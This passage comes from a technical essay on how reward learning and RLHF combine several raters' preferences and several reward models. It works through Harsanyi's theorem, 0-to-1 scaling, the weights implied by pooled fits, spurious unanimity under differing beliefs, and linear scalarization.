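and the average over n people is

(1/n)·Σᵢ (aᵢ·uᵢ(x) + bᵢ).

The equal chances explain the factor 1/n, but the weights also contain the multipliers aᵢ, which come from the observer's extended preferences. An observer who is impartial in Harsanyi's sense chooses B if the multipliers are 1 for both raters, but A if they are 10 for Tess and 1 for Sam.

Harsanyi expected well-informed observers to agree. He thought people's tastes differ because of causes such as biology and upbringing, so everyone should rank lives in the same way if the description of each life includes these causes. The philosopher John Broome replied in 1993 that a cause of a preference is not the same as its object. Two observers can read the same complete description of Tess's life and rank it differently, because their own upbringings still shape their rankings.

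VNM utility can also conflict with strength of preference. In the earlier example, B was 0.6 of the way from C to A for Tess in strength of preference but 0.9 in VNM utility. Suppose an observer thinks that Tess with A is as well off as Sam with C, that Tess with C is as well off as Sam with A, and that B leaves the two equally well off, 0.6 of the way from the lower level to the higher. These judgements seem reasonable, but the observer cannot hold all of them and also accept both raters' choices between lotteries, because those choices make B worth 0.9 to Tess and 0.6 to Sam. Tess then seems better off than Sam with B only because she dislikes risk.

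The philosopher John Rawls rejected the analogy between the observer's choice and a gamble. A person who takes a risk may personally gain or lose, but when a society follows the observer, some people lose so that others can gain. One can accept this objection and still use an observer to compare people's gains. In practice, somebody would have to make those comparisons for learned rewards, because ordinary preference data contain none.

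### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Another approach fixes the units by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, and then adds up the utilities. Economists call this relative utilitarianism, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for it in 1999. Tess's and Sam's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so this rule picks B.

Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of the rule from simpler axioms. They distinguish the menu, meaning the options currently available, from the larger set of possible options. Their rules must rank all lotteries over the menu, for every menu and every combination of individual VNM preferences. They require the collective ranking to satisfy the VNM axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity, which here means that exchanging people's preferences makes no difference. They then consider two conditions from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting:

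- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: preferences about options outside the menu do not affect the ranking of the menu.
- Menu independence: removing an option from the menu does not change the ranking of the others.

No rule satisfies all five requirements, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one of Arrow's two conditions at a time. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, which means that nobody likes it more than their favourite in the set or less than their least favourite.

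| Condition kept in full | Condition limited to comparable options | The only rule that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Menu independence | Add utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over the menu |
| Menu independence | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Add utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over all possible options |

Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1 options, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

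The example of Tess and Sam shows how the proof fixes the weights. A is best for Tess and worst for Sam, and C is the reverse. Swapping the two people has the same effect as swapping the two responses, so a collective that favours neither people nor labels must be indifferent between A and C. By Harsanyi's theorem, the collective's utility is a weighted sum of Tess's and Sam's utilities, and A and C have equal totals only if the weights on their 0-to-1 scales are equal. The full proof adds such polar options to the menu for every person. Adding them cannot change the ranking because they are comparable to the options already there.

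The result depends heavily on which options we include. For example, we can add a response Z that could injure someone. Sam finds Z no worse than A, but Tess is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of Z. Her utility for Z is therefore −9 on her old scale. The new scales are as follows.

| | A | B | C | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tess | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |
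| Sam | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.59 | 1.9 | 0 |

The best response is now C. Tess considers Z terrible, so she loses nine tenths of her influence over the other three responses, even though nobody would choose Z.

Leaving such options out can be worse. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from David Pearce involving five children. With one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. With the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and a cure saves the fifth. If the menu contains only these two options, scaling over the menu gives each child's favourite a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. The first option then totals 4 and the second totals 1, so the collective lets the fifth child die. If the scaling also includes possible options in which each of the other children dies, one toy is worth perhaps 0.001 to each of the four, while the cure is worth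 nearly 1 to the fifth, so the collective chooses the cure.

Scaling over the menu always reduces to majority voting when there are only two options, as in a comparison between two responses. This version of the rule would therefore discard any information about how much each rater cares. Scaling over all possible options avoids this, but for a language model those include every text it could produce, so each rater's unit would depend on the worst text anyone could think of.

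The rule can also rank options differently from a comparison of total dollars. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a seller charges students $20 and adults $35, or charges everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have paid beyond the price, is higher in dollars with the single price ($82,500) than with separate prices ($71,250). If there are as many students as adults and we scale each group's surplus from 0 to 1, the total is instead higher with separate prices (0.50) than with the single price (0.39). The ranking reverses because scaling gives more weight to the students' smaller surplus.

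Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling over the menu for bargaining and over all possible options for public policy. They warn that a planner who may choose the context separately for each decision can justify almost anything.

A related method, equal-variance scaling, divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options. Without Z, it gives Tess 0.91 times Sam's weight and selects B. Adding Z lowers her weight to 0.10 times his and changes the choice to C. Unlike 0-to-1 scaling, equal-variance scaling also depends on how many near-copies of each response the list contains.

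### The weights in a pooled fit

Developers rarely choose any of these rules. They usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, so the fitting procedure determines the weights. Rawat points out that the result depends on whom and what developers sample, how they model the answers and which loss they minimize, so pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference".

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual model, in which annotators have their own utilities, Gumbel noise of the same scale affects everyone's choices, and the reward model learns from win rates averaged over annotators. The common noise scale is already an interpersonal comparison, because it measures everyone's gains in units of noise. In the earlier experiment with rotated bars, that measure would make the most sensitive participant appear to care six times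 as much as the least sensitive one about the same difference.

Pooling then changes the weights again. Aouad and colleagues work them out for raters whose utilities are weighted sums of a response's features. Each rater has a personal list of coefficients, β, and the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The best fit matches the pooled choice rates, averaged against those feature differences. A standard identity for normal distributions, Stein's lemma, turns this into

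fitted coefficients ∝ average over raters of w(β)·β, where w(β) = E[p·(1 − p)].

Here p is the probability that the rater chooses the first response in a random pair. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when a rater is evenly divided and about 0.01 when the rater is 99% sure. Raters who are nearly certain therefore get less weight.

The table shows the size of this effect. A larger standard deviation means that the rater has stronger preferences relative to the noise.

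| Standard deviation of the rater's utility differences | Weight w | Influence (weight × standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

A rater whose utilities are ten times larger would have ten times the influence in an average of utilities, but has only 1.9 times the influence in the pooled fit. As raters become more decided, their weight approaches zero while their coefficients grow, so their influence levels off at about 0.40. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that the fit gives the most decided raters no influence in the limit. If every rater is nearly certain, they all have the same influence however large their utilities are. The pooled fit then amounts to equal-variance scaling, although nobody chose that rule or argued for it.

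### A harmful option that wins

The effect can reverse a decision. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 from some option compared with a default, and the other 30% lose 10. The average is

0.7·1 − 0.3·10 = −2.3.

In the Bradley–Terry model, users who gain 1 choose the option 73% of the time, and users who lose 10 almost never do. The option wins 51.2% of all comparisons, so its score in the pooled fit is about 0.05 above the default's. If the minority lost 1,000 instead of 10, the average would fall to −299.3, but the fitted score would hardly change.

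This is a serious failure if the figures of 1 and −10 are comparable. Aouad and colleagues make them comparable by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Suppose instead that the minority lose only 1 and their choices contain a tenth as much noise. The minority would give the same answers, but the average would be +0.4, so the pooled fit's preference for the option would be correct. No number of ordinary comparisons can distinguish these two populations, and even perfect lottery data would not supply a common unit for comparing people's gains and losses.

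### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a correction for the case where noise is equal and tastes vary symmetrically. Symmetry here means that for every user who likes a response more than average by some amount, there is in effect another who likes it less by the same amount. A majority then chooses one response over another exactly when the first has the higher average utility.

Their method, the Sign Estimator, therefore chooses scores whose order agrees with as many recorded choices as possible. It counts correct and incorrect predictions, regardless of how confident they are. Ordinary fitting can go wrong even with symmetric tastes. Suppose half of the raters value two features at 2 and −1, and the other half at 0 and 1. On average the second feature is worth nothing, but the pooled fit from the previous formula gives it about 0.23 times the weight of the first. The Sign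 Estimator gives it zero weight, given enough data.

The correction does not help with the option that harms 30% of users. Their losses are much further from the average than the majority's gains, so tastes are not symmetric. Since the option wins 51.2% of comparisons, the Sign Estimator ranks it higher too.

To test the method without exact symmetry, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people by giving GPT-4o-mini summaries of real people's survey answers. For 43,834 pairs of responses, they recorded how likely each persona was to prefer one response over the other. They fitted a utility to each persona and treated the average utility as the true one. Standard fitting disagreed with the population's preferences on about 12% of pairs, and the Sign Estimator on about 8%. When they increased the variance of the personas' utilities twelvefold, the figures rose to 18% and 11%.

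The improvement is substantial, and the method needs only a different loss function. But the test used simulated personas, whose probabilities for the same pair differed by only 10 percentage points on average. It also measured each persona's utilities in units of noise, so it could not test whether those units are comparable across personas. The method can also need a lot of data, because the proven error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as many.

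### What one answer per person can guarantee

Without symmetry, even unlimited data may not identify the best response. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy. As described earlier, they multiply everyone's utilities by a common factor β. If each person answers one question and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

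(β/2)·(1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. The 39% mentioned earlier is the reciprocal of the value for β = 5.

The proof constructs a population whose answers contain no useful information. When β is 5, 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.5% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses the special response, and the majority rejects it only slightly more than half the time. These tendencies cancel, so every comparison splits evenly and no method can use the comparisons to identify the special response. Yet the special response has an average utility of about 0.025, compared with 0.010 for each of the others.

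Nash learning from human feedback, the head-to-head method mentioned earlier, matches this lower bound. Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 when β is 5, when nothing limits how far the policy may move from its starting model.

These bounds again depend on a common unit. If the 97.5% in the example were a hundred times noisier than the others, they could value the ordinary responses at 1 instead of 0.01 and still give the same answers. The special response would then be by far the worst on average.

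Personalization can avoid some of these trade-offs. If Tess gets A and Sam gets C, both have their favourite response, so the outcome is best under any positive weights. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let a policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. Training a separate policy for each group would not work, because the groups may overlap and a user in two groups can receive only one policy. Their method learns a single policy that, with enough comparisons, achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound within every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

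Brodkey and colleagues tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. They measured welfare by averaging the remaining ratings, which treats a point on one person's scale as worth the same as a point on another's.

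## When raters disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem applies to lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. Raters who compare two responses usually have to supply their own probabilities. Raters who want the same thing may choose different responses because they disagree about whether a drug is safe or whether a program will run. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that everyone wants peace and prosperity but people differ widely on how to get them. Raters can also pick the same response while disagreeing about both the facts and the goal.

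### Subjective expected utility

Savage's theory, published in 1954, covers choices without given odds. The options are acts, as in the earlier result about policies, but here an act yields a single outcome in each state instead of a lottery. A person who satisfies Savage's axioms ranks acts by their subjective expected utility,

SEU(f) = Σₛ p(s)·u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The probabilities p are the person's beliefs, and the utilities u are the person's tastes. A person's preferences determine p completely, and they determine u up to a positive multiplier and a constant. This separation of beliefs from tastes relies on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

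Suppose a town council asks a language model whether to build a bypass. Response A recommends building it, and response B recommends further study. Two raters, Nina and Omar, judge each response by what would happen if the council followed it. Nina wants a quiet high street and is 90% sure that a bypass would reduce traffic there. Omar owns a shop on the high street, wants more passing trade, and is 90% sure that a bypass would bring more visitors.

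| | A, if traffic falls | A, if traffic grows | Probability of a fall | Expected utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 1 | −1 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Omar | −1 | 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two utilities | 0 | 0 | any | 0 | 0.1 |

Both raters choose A. But if we weight them equally, A has a utility of 0 whether traffic falls or grows, so the collective prefers B whatever it believes about traffic. A preference dataset would record two votes for A.

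### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, meaning that people share a preference but have opposed reasons for it. He argues that the collective has no reason to adopt such a preference, because a bare preference is not a reason and the individuals' actual reasons point in opposite directions. A may still be the right choice, but the agreement between Nina and Omar is no argument for it.

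Gilboa and colleagues give a starker example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling the duel off and −5 to dying. A duellist wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. If each thinks his own chance is 85%, each expects a utility of 0.1 from fighting. Their chances can't both be that high, and their average utility is −2 whoever wins.

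Small disagreements are enough to cause the same problem as the extreme ones in these examples. Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 60% and another gives it 70%. A second event occurs if the first does not, or if the first does and a separate one-in-five draw also succeeds. The first person gives this second event 52% and the other gives it 44%. If they have opposite tastes about two outcomes, both will prefer an act that yields the first person's favourite when the second event occurs, and the other person's favourite when it doesn't, to the reverse act. Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms, which let us divide events as finely as we like, any difference in beliefs produces infinitely many such cases when tastes conflict.

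### Mongin's impossibility theorem

The Pareto condition applies to spurious agreements as well as genuine ones, and this makes Harsanyi's result break down. Mongin proved an impossibility theorem in Savage's framework in 1995. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, proved a version in 1998 for acts whose outcomes can be lotteries. He assumes that every person and the collective maximize subjective expected utility, with utilities that don't depend on the state. Two conditions describe how much people differ:

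- Their utilities are affinely independent, which is equivalent to the Independent Prospects condition from Harsanyi's original proof.
- Their beliefs are linearly independent, so nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'.

Under Pareto indifference, the first condition forces the collective to adopt one person's beliefs, and the second forces it to adopt one person's tastes or their exact reverse. Two people meet both conditions if their beliefs differ and neither utility is a rescaled or reversed version of the other. Nina's and Omar's utilities qualify because their tastes conflict over traffic but they agree about B.

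| Pareto condition | Collectives that remain possible for two such people |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | One person's preferences, or that person's beliefs with reversed tastes |
| Semistrong Pareto | One person's preferences |
| The collective prefers whatever everyone strictly prefers | One person's preferences |
| Strong Pareto | None |

The proof starts in the same way as Harsanyi's. Pareto indifference implies that the collective's expected utility is a weighted sum of Nina's and Omar's, plus a constant, where each of them uses their own beliefs. Call the weights a and b. We can then look at how much an outcome x contributes in each state, ignoring constants:

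- if traffic falls: p₀(fall)·u₀(x) = 0.9a·u_Nina(x) + 0.1b·u_Omar(x);
- if traffic grows: p₀(growth)·u₀(x) = 0.1a·u_Nina(x) + 0.9b·u_Omar(x).

The collective has only one utility function, u₀, so it must trade Nina's gains against Omar's in the same way in both states. But the ratio of their weights is 9a to b in the first state and a to 9b in the second. These ratios are equal only if a or b is zero. If a is zero, the two equations force the collective to share Omar's beliefs, so its preferences are identical to his. Strong Pareto rules this out because it requires the collective to follow Nina's preference whenever Omar is indifferent.

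The independence conditions matter. Suppose we add two raters, one with Nina's tastes and Omar's beliefs and one with Omar's tastes and Nina's beliefs. If we add up all four expected utilities, Nina's and Omar's tastes get equal weight in each state. The sum is therefore the expected utility of a collective with a belief of 50% and the average of everyone's tastes, and it satisfies strong Pareto. The two new raters each expect −0.8 from A, so the group no longer unanimously favors A. More generally, equal weights work whenever beliefs and tastes are statistically independent across the group. Problems arise when people's beliefs are related to what they want, as they often are on controversial topics.

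### Restricting the Pareto condition

Peitler and Schlag sort the utilitarian responses to the impossibility into those that weaken the Pareto condition and those that weaken the collective's rationality. Gilboa and colleagues weaken the Pareto condition by applying it only to acts whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. The collective must be indifferent between two such acts whenever all individuals are.

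They prove that this holds exactly when the collective's utility is a linear combination of individual utilities and its belief is a linear combination of individual beliefs. The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem. The result about beliefs is more surprising, since the condition applies only to agreed probabilities. If everyone gives an event a 50% chance, they are all indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The collective must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event 50%. Savage's framework contains enough events with agreed probabilities to extend this argument to all the others.

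The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on tastes, so a developer could trust Nina's forecast more without giving her wishes more influence. With equal weights on tastes, the collective chooses B over A, which is the right choice if we reject spurious agreement. If the raters have the same tastes but different beliefs, the collective still respects unanimity as long as the weights on beliefs are non-negative.

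Averaging beliefs can fail even when everyone agrees on a probability, as Mongin shows with an urn. Suppose 10% of the balls are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. They then state the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white answers 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew black answers 90%. If both answer 10%, any linear combination of their beliefs with weights that add up to 1 also gives 10%. But an observer who knows the procedure can infer that both drew white, so the total is certainly even.

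The two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. Raters who work separately cannot do this, and each may have noticed a different warning sign in a response. Averaging their probabilities then discards some of what they collectively know.

Mongin also extends his objection to cases without uncertainty. Two groups may agree that a bridge will bring both modern life and prosperity to a traditional country. One group wants only modern life and the other wants only prosperity, yet both support the bridge because each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other. Mongin regards this agreement as spurious too. The objection seems weaker here than in the duel, where at least one person has made a fatal mistake, because both groups get what they expect and consider it an improvement.

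### Beliefs that update consistently

Franz Dietrich's 2021 proposal, which also weakens the Pareto condition, requires the collective to learn from evidence by Bayes' rule. Linear averaging generally violates this requirement, because the result depends on whether probabilities are averaged before or after the evidence arrives. Suppose Nina and Omar learn the result of a traffic study that was three times as likely if a bypass reduces traffic as if it increases it. Nina's probability that the bypass reduces traffic rises from 90% to 96%, and Omar's rises from 10% to 25%. The average of their new probabilities is 61%, but a collective that started with their original average of 50% and updated by Bayes' rule would now be at 75%.

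Dietrich's solution combines beliefs geometrically and utilities linearly. For two people with equal weights and two states, the combined odds are the square root of the product of their individual odds. Nina's and Omar's original odds are 9 and 1/9, so the combined odds are 1, or 50%. After the study, their individual odds are 27 and 1/3, so the combined odds are 3, or 75%, the same as updating the original combined odds directly. The disadvantage is that anyone with a positive weight can make the collective rule out a state by giving it zero probability, however likely the others think it is.

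### Weakening the collective's rationality

We could instead keep the full Pareto condition and let the collective violate some of the axioms. One simple rule adds people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own beliefs. For Nina and Omar, this gives 1.6 for A and 0.2 for B, so the collective endorses A. The rule satisfies strong Pareto, but no single belief and state-independent utility can explain the choices it produces.

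In 2019 Yves Sprumont derived a rule of this general type by weakening the axioms for the collective. His rule also depends on a reference set of relevant outcomes. Peitler and Schlag object that his axioms don't determine which outcomes belong in that set.

Relaxing rationality assumptions does not always avoid the impossibility. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, considers a wide class of preferences that includes many alternatives to expected utility, and again finds an impossibility unless everyone maximizes subjective expected utility with the same beliefs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) concludes that satisfying Pareto without ignoring somebody remains difficult, even if the collective can respond flexibly to individual beliefs.

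Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, propose a compromise between the two approaches that mixes the weighted sum of people's own expected utilities with an expected utility based on a collective belief and a collective utility. With equal weights on Nina and Omar, A is worth 0.8 on the first component and 0 on the second, while B is worth 0.1 on both. The rule chooses A whenever the first component has more than an eighth of the weight, so someone who considers the agreement spurious would need to keep that weight very small.

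### Utilities that depend on the state

An outcome's value sometimes depends on the state. Money, for example, may be worth less to someone who is dying. Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if we allow such preferences and add no other conditions. The sum of people's own expected utilities then counts as an acceptable collective preference, because the collective may value outcomes differently in each state.

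This collective gives Nina's tastes nine times the weight of Omar's if traffic falls, and Omar's nine times the weight of Nina's if traffic grows. It therefore values whichever kind of street results, quiet or busy. Without further assumptions, we also can no longer infer its beliefs from its preferences. We can double an outcome's utility in a state and halve the state's probability without changing any choice, provided we rescale the other utilities and probabilities to match.

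Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed recovering a person's beliefs by also asking what that person would prefer if their probabilities had certain given values. But once beliefs are well defined again, versions of the impossibility return. Mongin proves that if people's utilities are affinely independent in every state of some set, the collective must adopt one person's relative probabilities for those states. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* finds that two people can reach a Pareto compromise only under very restrictive conditions, even if utilities can vary between states.

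### Raters who are not sure

So far, everyone has had exact probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, let each person have a range of plausible probabilities. A person considers one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the range. Otherwise the person may reserve judgement.

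Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that, under the Pareto condition, every person can have a positive weight as long as all the ranges share at least one probability distribution. Suppose Nina puts the probability that traffic falls at 60–90% and Omar puts it at 10–60%, so their ranges share 60%. At that probability, Nina still expects 0.2 from A, but Omar expects −0.2. He can no longer say that A is better than B, so the spurious agreement disappears.

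Kurata and Nakamura then ask what follows if the collective also respects reservations. Under their new condition, the collective should not consider X at least as good as Y if nobody does. Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, and gives Bob the reverse. Both think the first state has a probability between 20% and 80%. Ann expects 10 from the reform if the probability is 80%, and Bob expects 10 if it is 20%, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good. But the average utility of the reform is −20 in both states, so a collective with equal weights should prefer the status quo, which the new condition forbids.

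The politicians' agreement is still spurious because, although they have the same range of beliefs, each relies on a different part of it. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are affinely independent, this condition forces the collective to adopt one person's tastes unless everyone with a positive weight has the same exact belief. They therefore restrict the condition to cases without conflicting tastes. Then, for every way of choosing one belief from each person's range, the collective's range must include some weighted average of the chosen beliefs, so the collective can't simply discard a cautious rater's doubts.

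Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study people who agree on probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. They show that respecting reserved judgements has a similar effect on utilities. For every combination of utilities that people find plausible, the collective must also consider some weighted sum of them. If raters must always choose a winner, the resulting dataset can't distinguish these reservations from firm preferences.

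### Weights that shift with predictive success

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, takes the opposite approach from Gilboa and colleagues. He imagines two parties, such as countries or companies, that might build a machine together. If they can't agree on its policy, they may build competing machines and, in the worst case, start an arms race. He therefore looks for Pareto optimal policies, meaning no other policy is better for both parties when each judges by its own beliefs.

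The parties may choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. Every Pareto optimal policy then maximizes

w₁·E₁[U₁] + w₂·E₂[U₂]

for some non-negative weights, where E₁ uses the first party's beliefs and E₂ the second's. This is the same as the best policy for a single agent who thinks the world was chosen by a weighted coin. With probability w₁, the world works as the first party believes and only that party's utility counts. With probability w₂, the same holds for the second party.

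As this agent observes the world, it learns which side the coin probably landed on. By Bayes' rule, each party's weight changes as follows:

new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that party gave to what happened.

Suppose Nina and Omar start with weights of 0.5 each, and the machine observes that traffic has fallen, which Nina had given a probability of 90% and Omar 10%. Their weights become proportional to 0.45 and 0.05, which is 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. If the machine must then choose between keeping the street quiet and making it busy again, the quiet street is worth 0.9·1 − 0.1·1 = 0.8 and the busy one −0.8, so it keeps the street quiet, as Nina wants.

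Omar would have accepted this arrangement in advance because he was 90% sure that the shift in weights would favour him. He and Nina each expected a utility of 0.8 from it. With equal weights, the two streets would have scored the same, and tossing a coin would have given Omar and Nina an expected utility of 0 each. The shifting weights work like a bet on whose beliefs are right, with influence over the machine as the stake.

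Parties with the same beliefs give the same probability to whatever happens, so their weights never change and Harsanyi's weighted sum follows as a special case. When beliefs differ, even small differences in accuracy compound. If Nina and Omar start with equal weights, and Nina gives 60% to each of 20 events that occur while Omar gives each 50%, the weights become about 38 to 1 in Nina's favor. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) also deals with shifting priorities, and in 2018 Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell implemented a simple agent of this kind.

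The state-dependent collective from earlier uses the same ratios, 9 to 1 if traffic falls and 1 to 9 if it grows. Its seemingly strange taste for whatever happens makes more sense as the settlement of a bet between Nina and Omar. But like the duellists, they both accept the bet because each is confident of winning, and Gilboa and colleagues reject that kind of agreement.

Which view is right depends on what the aggregation is for. If the parties can walk away, they will do so when neither expects to benefit from the policy, which is a strong practical reason to use Critch's approach. He also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so neither has private evidence like the balls from the urn. Raters, however, don't negotiate over the trained model and rarely learn what other raters believe. It would also be odd to give Nina's wishes for the town more weight because she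 is good at predicting traffic. A developer could use her record to decide how far to trust her forecasts without changing the weight on her wishes.

### Separating beliefs from tastes in the data

A single comparison can't show how much of a choice comes from beliefs and how much from tastes. Suppose two raters both value B at 0. One thinks a claim in A is 90% likely to be true, and values A at 3 if it is true and −7 if it is false. The other thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, and values A at 7 if it is true and −3 if it is false. A's expected utility is 2 for both raters. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utility as the score, both choose A 88% of the time.

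If the claim turns out to be false, the first rater loses more than twice as much as the second. The reward model contains only the gap of 2, so developers can't work out what either rater would have wanted had they known the correct facts. Developers would have to collect new comparisons or ask raters differently.

One remedy is to stop relying on raters for factual questions. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues ranked a language model's responses automatically, for example by the share of their claims that agreed with a reference source, and trained the model on the resulting pairs. Their 7-billion-parameter model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions than Llama 2's chat model of the same size, which Meta had trained on human preferences. This method works for claims that someone can look up, but it can't settle disagreements about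 predictions, such as how a new bypass will affect traffic.

Another approach is to show raters the outcome of a response before they rate it. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In one of their settings, a chatbot advises shoppers. Someone who rates the conversation immediately may reward a confident claim that the product has a feature it lacks. If the rater first sees a simulated outcome of the purchase, the rating reflects whether the advice helped. The researchers report that this improved alignment over ordinary RLHF, both in experiments and in human evaluations.

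Hindsight would remove the spurious agreement about the bypass. If Nina and Omar saw that traffic had fallen, Nina would still prefer A but Omar would switch to B. If they saw that it had grown, Omar would still prefer A but Nina would switch to B. Averaged over the two raters, A would be worth 0 in both cases, less than B. In general, however, the ratings depend on how often the simulation produces each outcome. The simulation's probabilities replace the raters' own, so developers still have to decide whose forecast to use.

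Developers can also ask about beliefs and tastes separately. Nina and Omar could each state how likely traffic is to fall, then rate A twice, once assuming it falls and once assuming it grows. The developer could then weight each person's two ratings by the probabilities that the best evidence supports. DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot (2022) took a step in this direction. Its raters saw evidence from a web search next to factual claims, and they answered questions about specific rules as well as choosing the better response. For factual questions, the evidence supported the chatbot's answer 78% of the time, so raters still had to notice when it did not.

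Full separation would require raters to judge a response under every combination of disputed facts, and ten independent yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations. Developers could limit the extra questions to the one or two facts that would change a rater's choice, but they would first have to find out which facts those are.

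## Arguments for adding several reward models linearly

So far, the sums have run over people, but developers also add up objectives. They might train one reward model on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harmlessness, then combine the two scores. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the usual training objective as

w₁·E[r₁] + … + w_d·E[r_d] − penalty,

where r₁ to r_d are the reward models, each average runs over prompts and the policy's responses, and the penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model. Combining reward functions by a weighted sum is called linear scalarization.

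Harsanyi's theorem seems to support adding reward models linearly if we treat each objective as an individual. The first premise holds by definition, because each reward model ranks lotteries over responses by their average score. The second holds if the developer's overall preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. The third, Pareto indifference, means that the developer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever they have the same average score on every objective. If all three premises hold, the developer's utility must be a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant.

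### A version for sequential decisions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. Their agent chooses an action in each state and receives k separate rewards at every step. The value of a policy on objective i, written Jᵢ, is the expected total of reward i, discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step into the future. A multi-objective rule uses J₁, …, J_k to rank all policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, gives the same ranking as the rule, then some weighted sum of the k rewards does too.

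This set-up includes two of Harsanyi's premises. The overall ranking is an expected-utility ranking because it comes from a single reward. The rule also uses only the values Jᵢ, so it ranks two policies equally if they match on every objective, which is Pareto indifference.

Unlike in Harsanyi's setting, an outcome here is a whole trajectory, an endless sequence of states and actions, and there may be infinitely many trajectories. The agent can also choose only the lotteries over trajectories that some policy produces in its environment. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's theorem generally fails under these conditions.

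Their proof avoids this problem by describing each policy with a finite list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted. Jᵢ is the dot product of this list with the list of rewards for objective i, much as expected utility is a dot product of probabilities and utilities. Policies cannot produce every list, but small changes to a policy that tries every action can shift its list in all the relevant directions. A shift that leaves every Jᵢ unchanged must also leave the value of the single reward unchanged, so that value is a weighted sum of the Jᵢ. As in Harsanyi's version with Pareto indifference, the weights can have any sign.

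It follows that no single Markovian reward can express several natural rules:

| Rule | How it ranks policies |
|---|---|
| LexMax | By the first objective, with later objectives only breaking ties |
| MaxMin | By the lowest of the values Jᵢ |
| MaxSat | By the number of objectives that reach their thresholds |
| ConSat | By the first objective until it reaches a threshold, then by the second |

The exceptions are cases where the rule has nothing to trade off, such as MaxMin when the same objective is always the lowest.

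Skalse and Abate see this as a limitation of ordinary rewards. They suggest training directly on smooth functions of the values Jᵢ, including a soft version of MaxMin. Someone who thinks that overall preferences must satisfy the VNM axioms could instead reject the four rules. The theorem is compatible with both views, because it shows only that a developer can't have both such a rule and a single reward.

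It also concerns the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes it optimal, such as one that gives 0 for the policy's actions and −1 for all others. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to match because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy.

### Objectives with different discount rates

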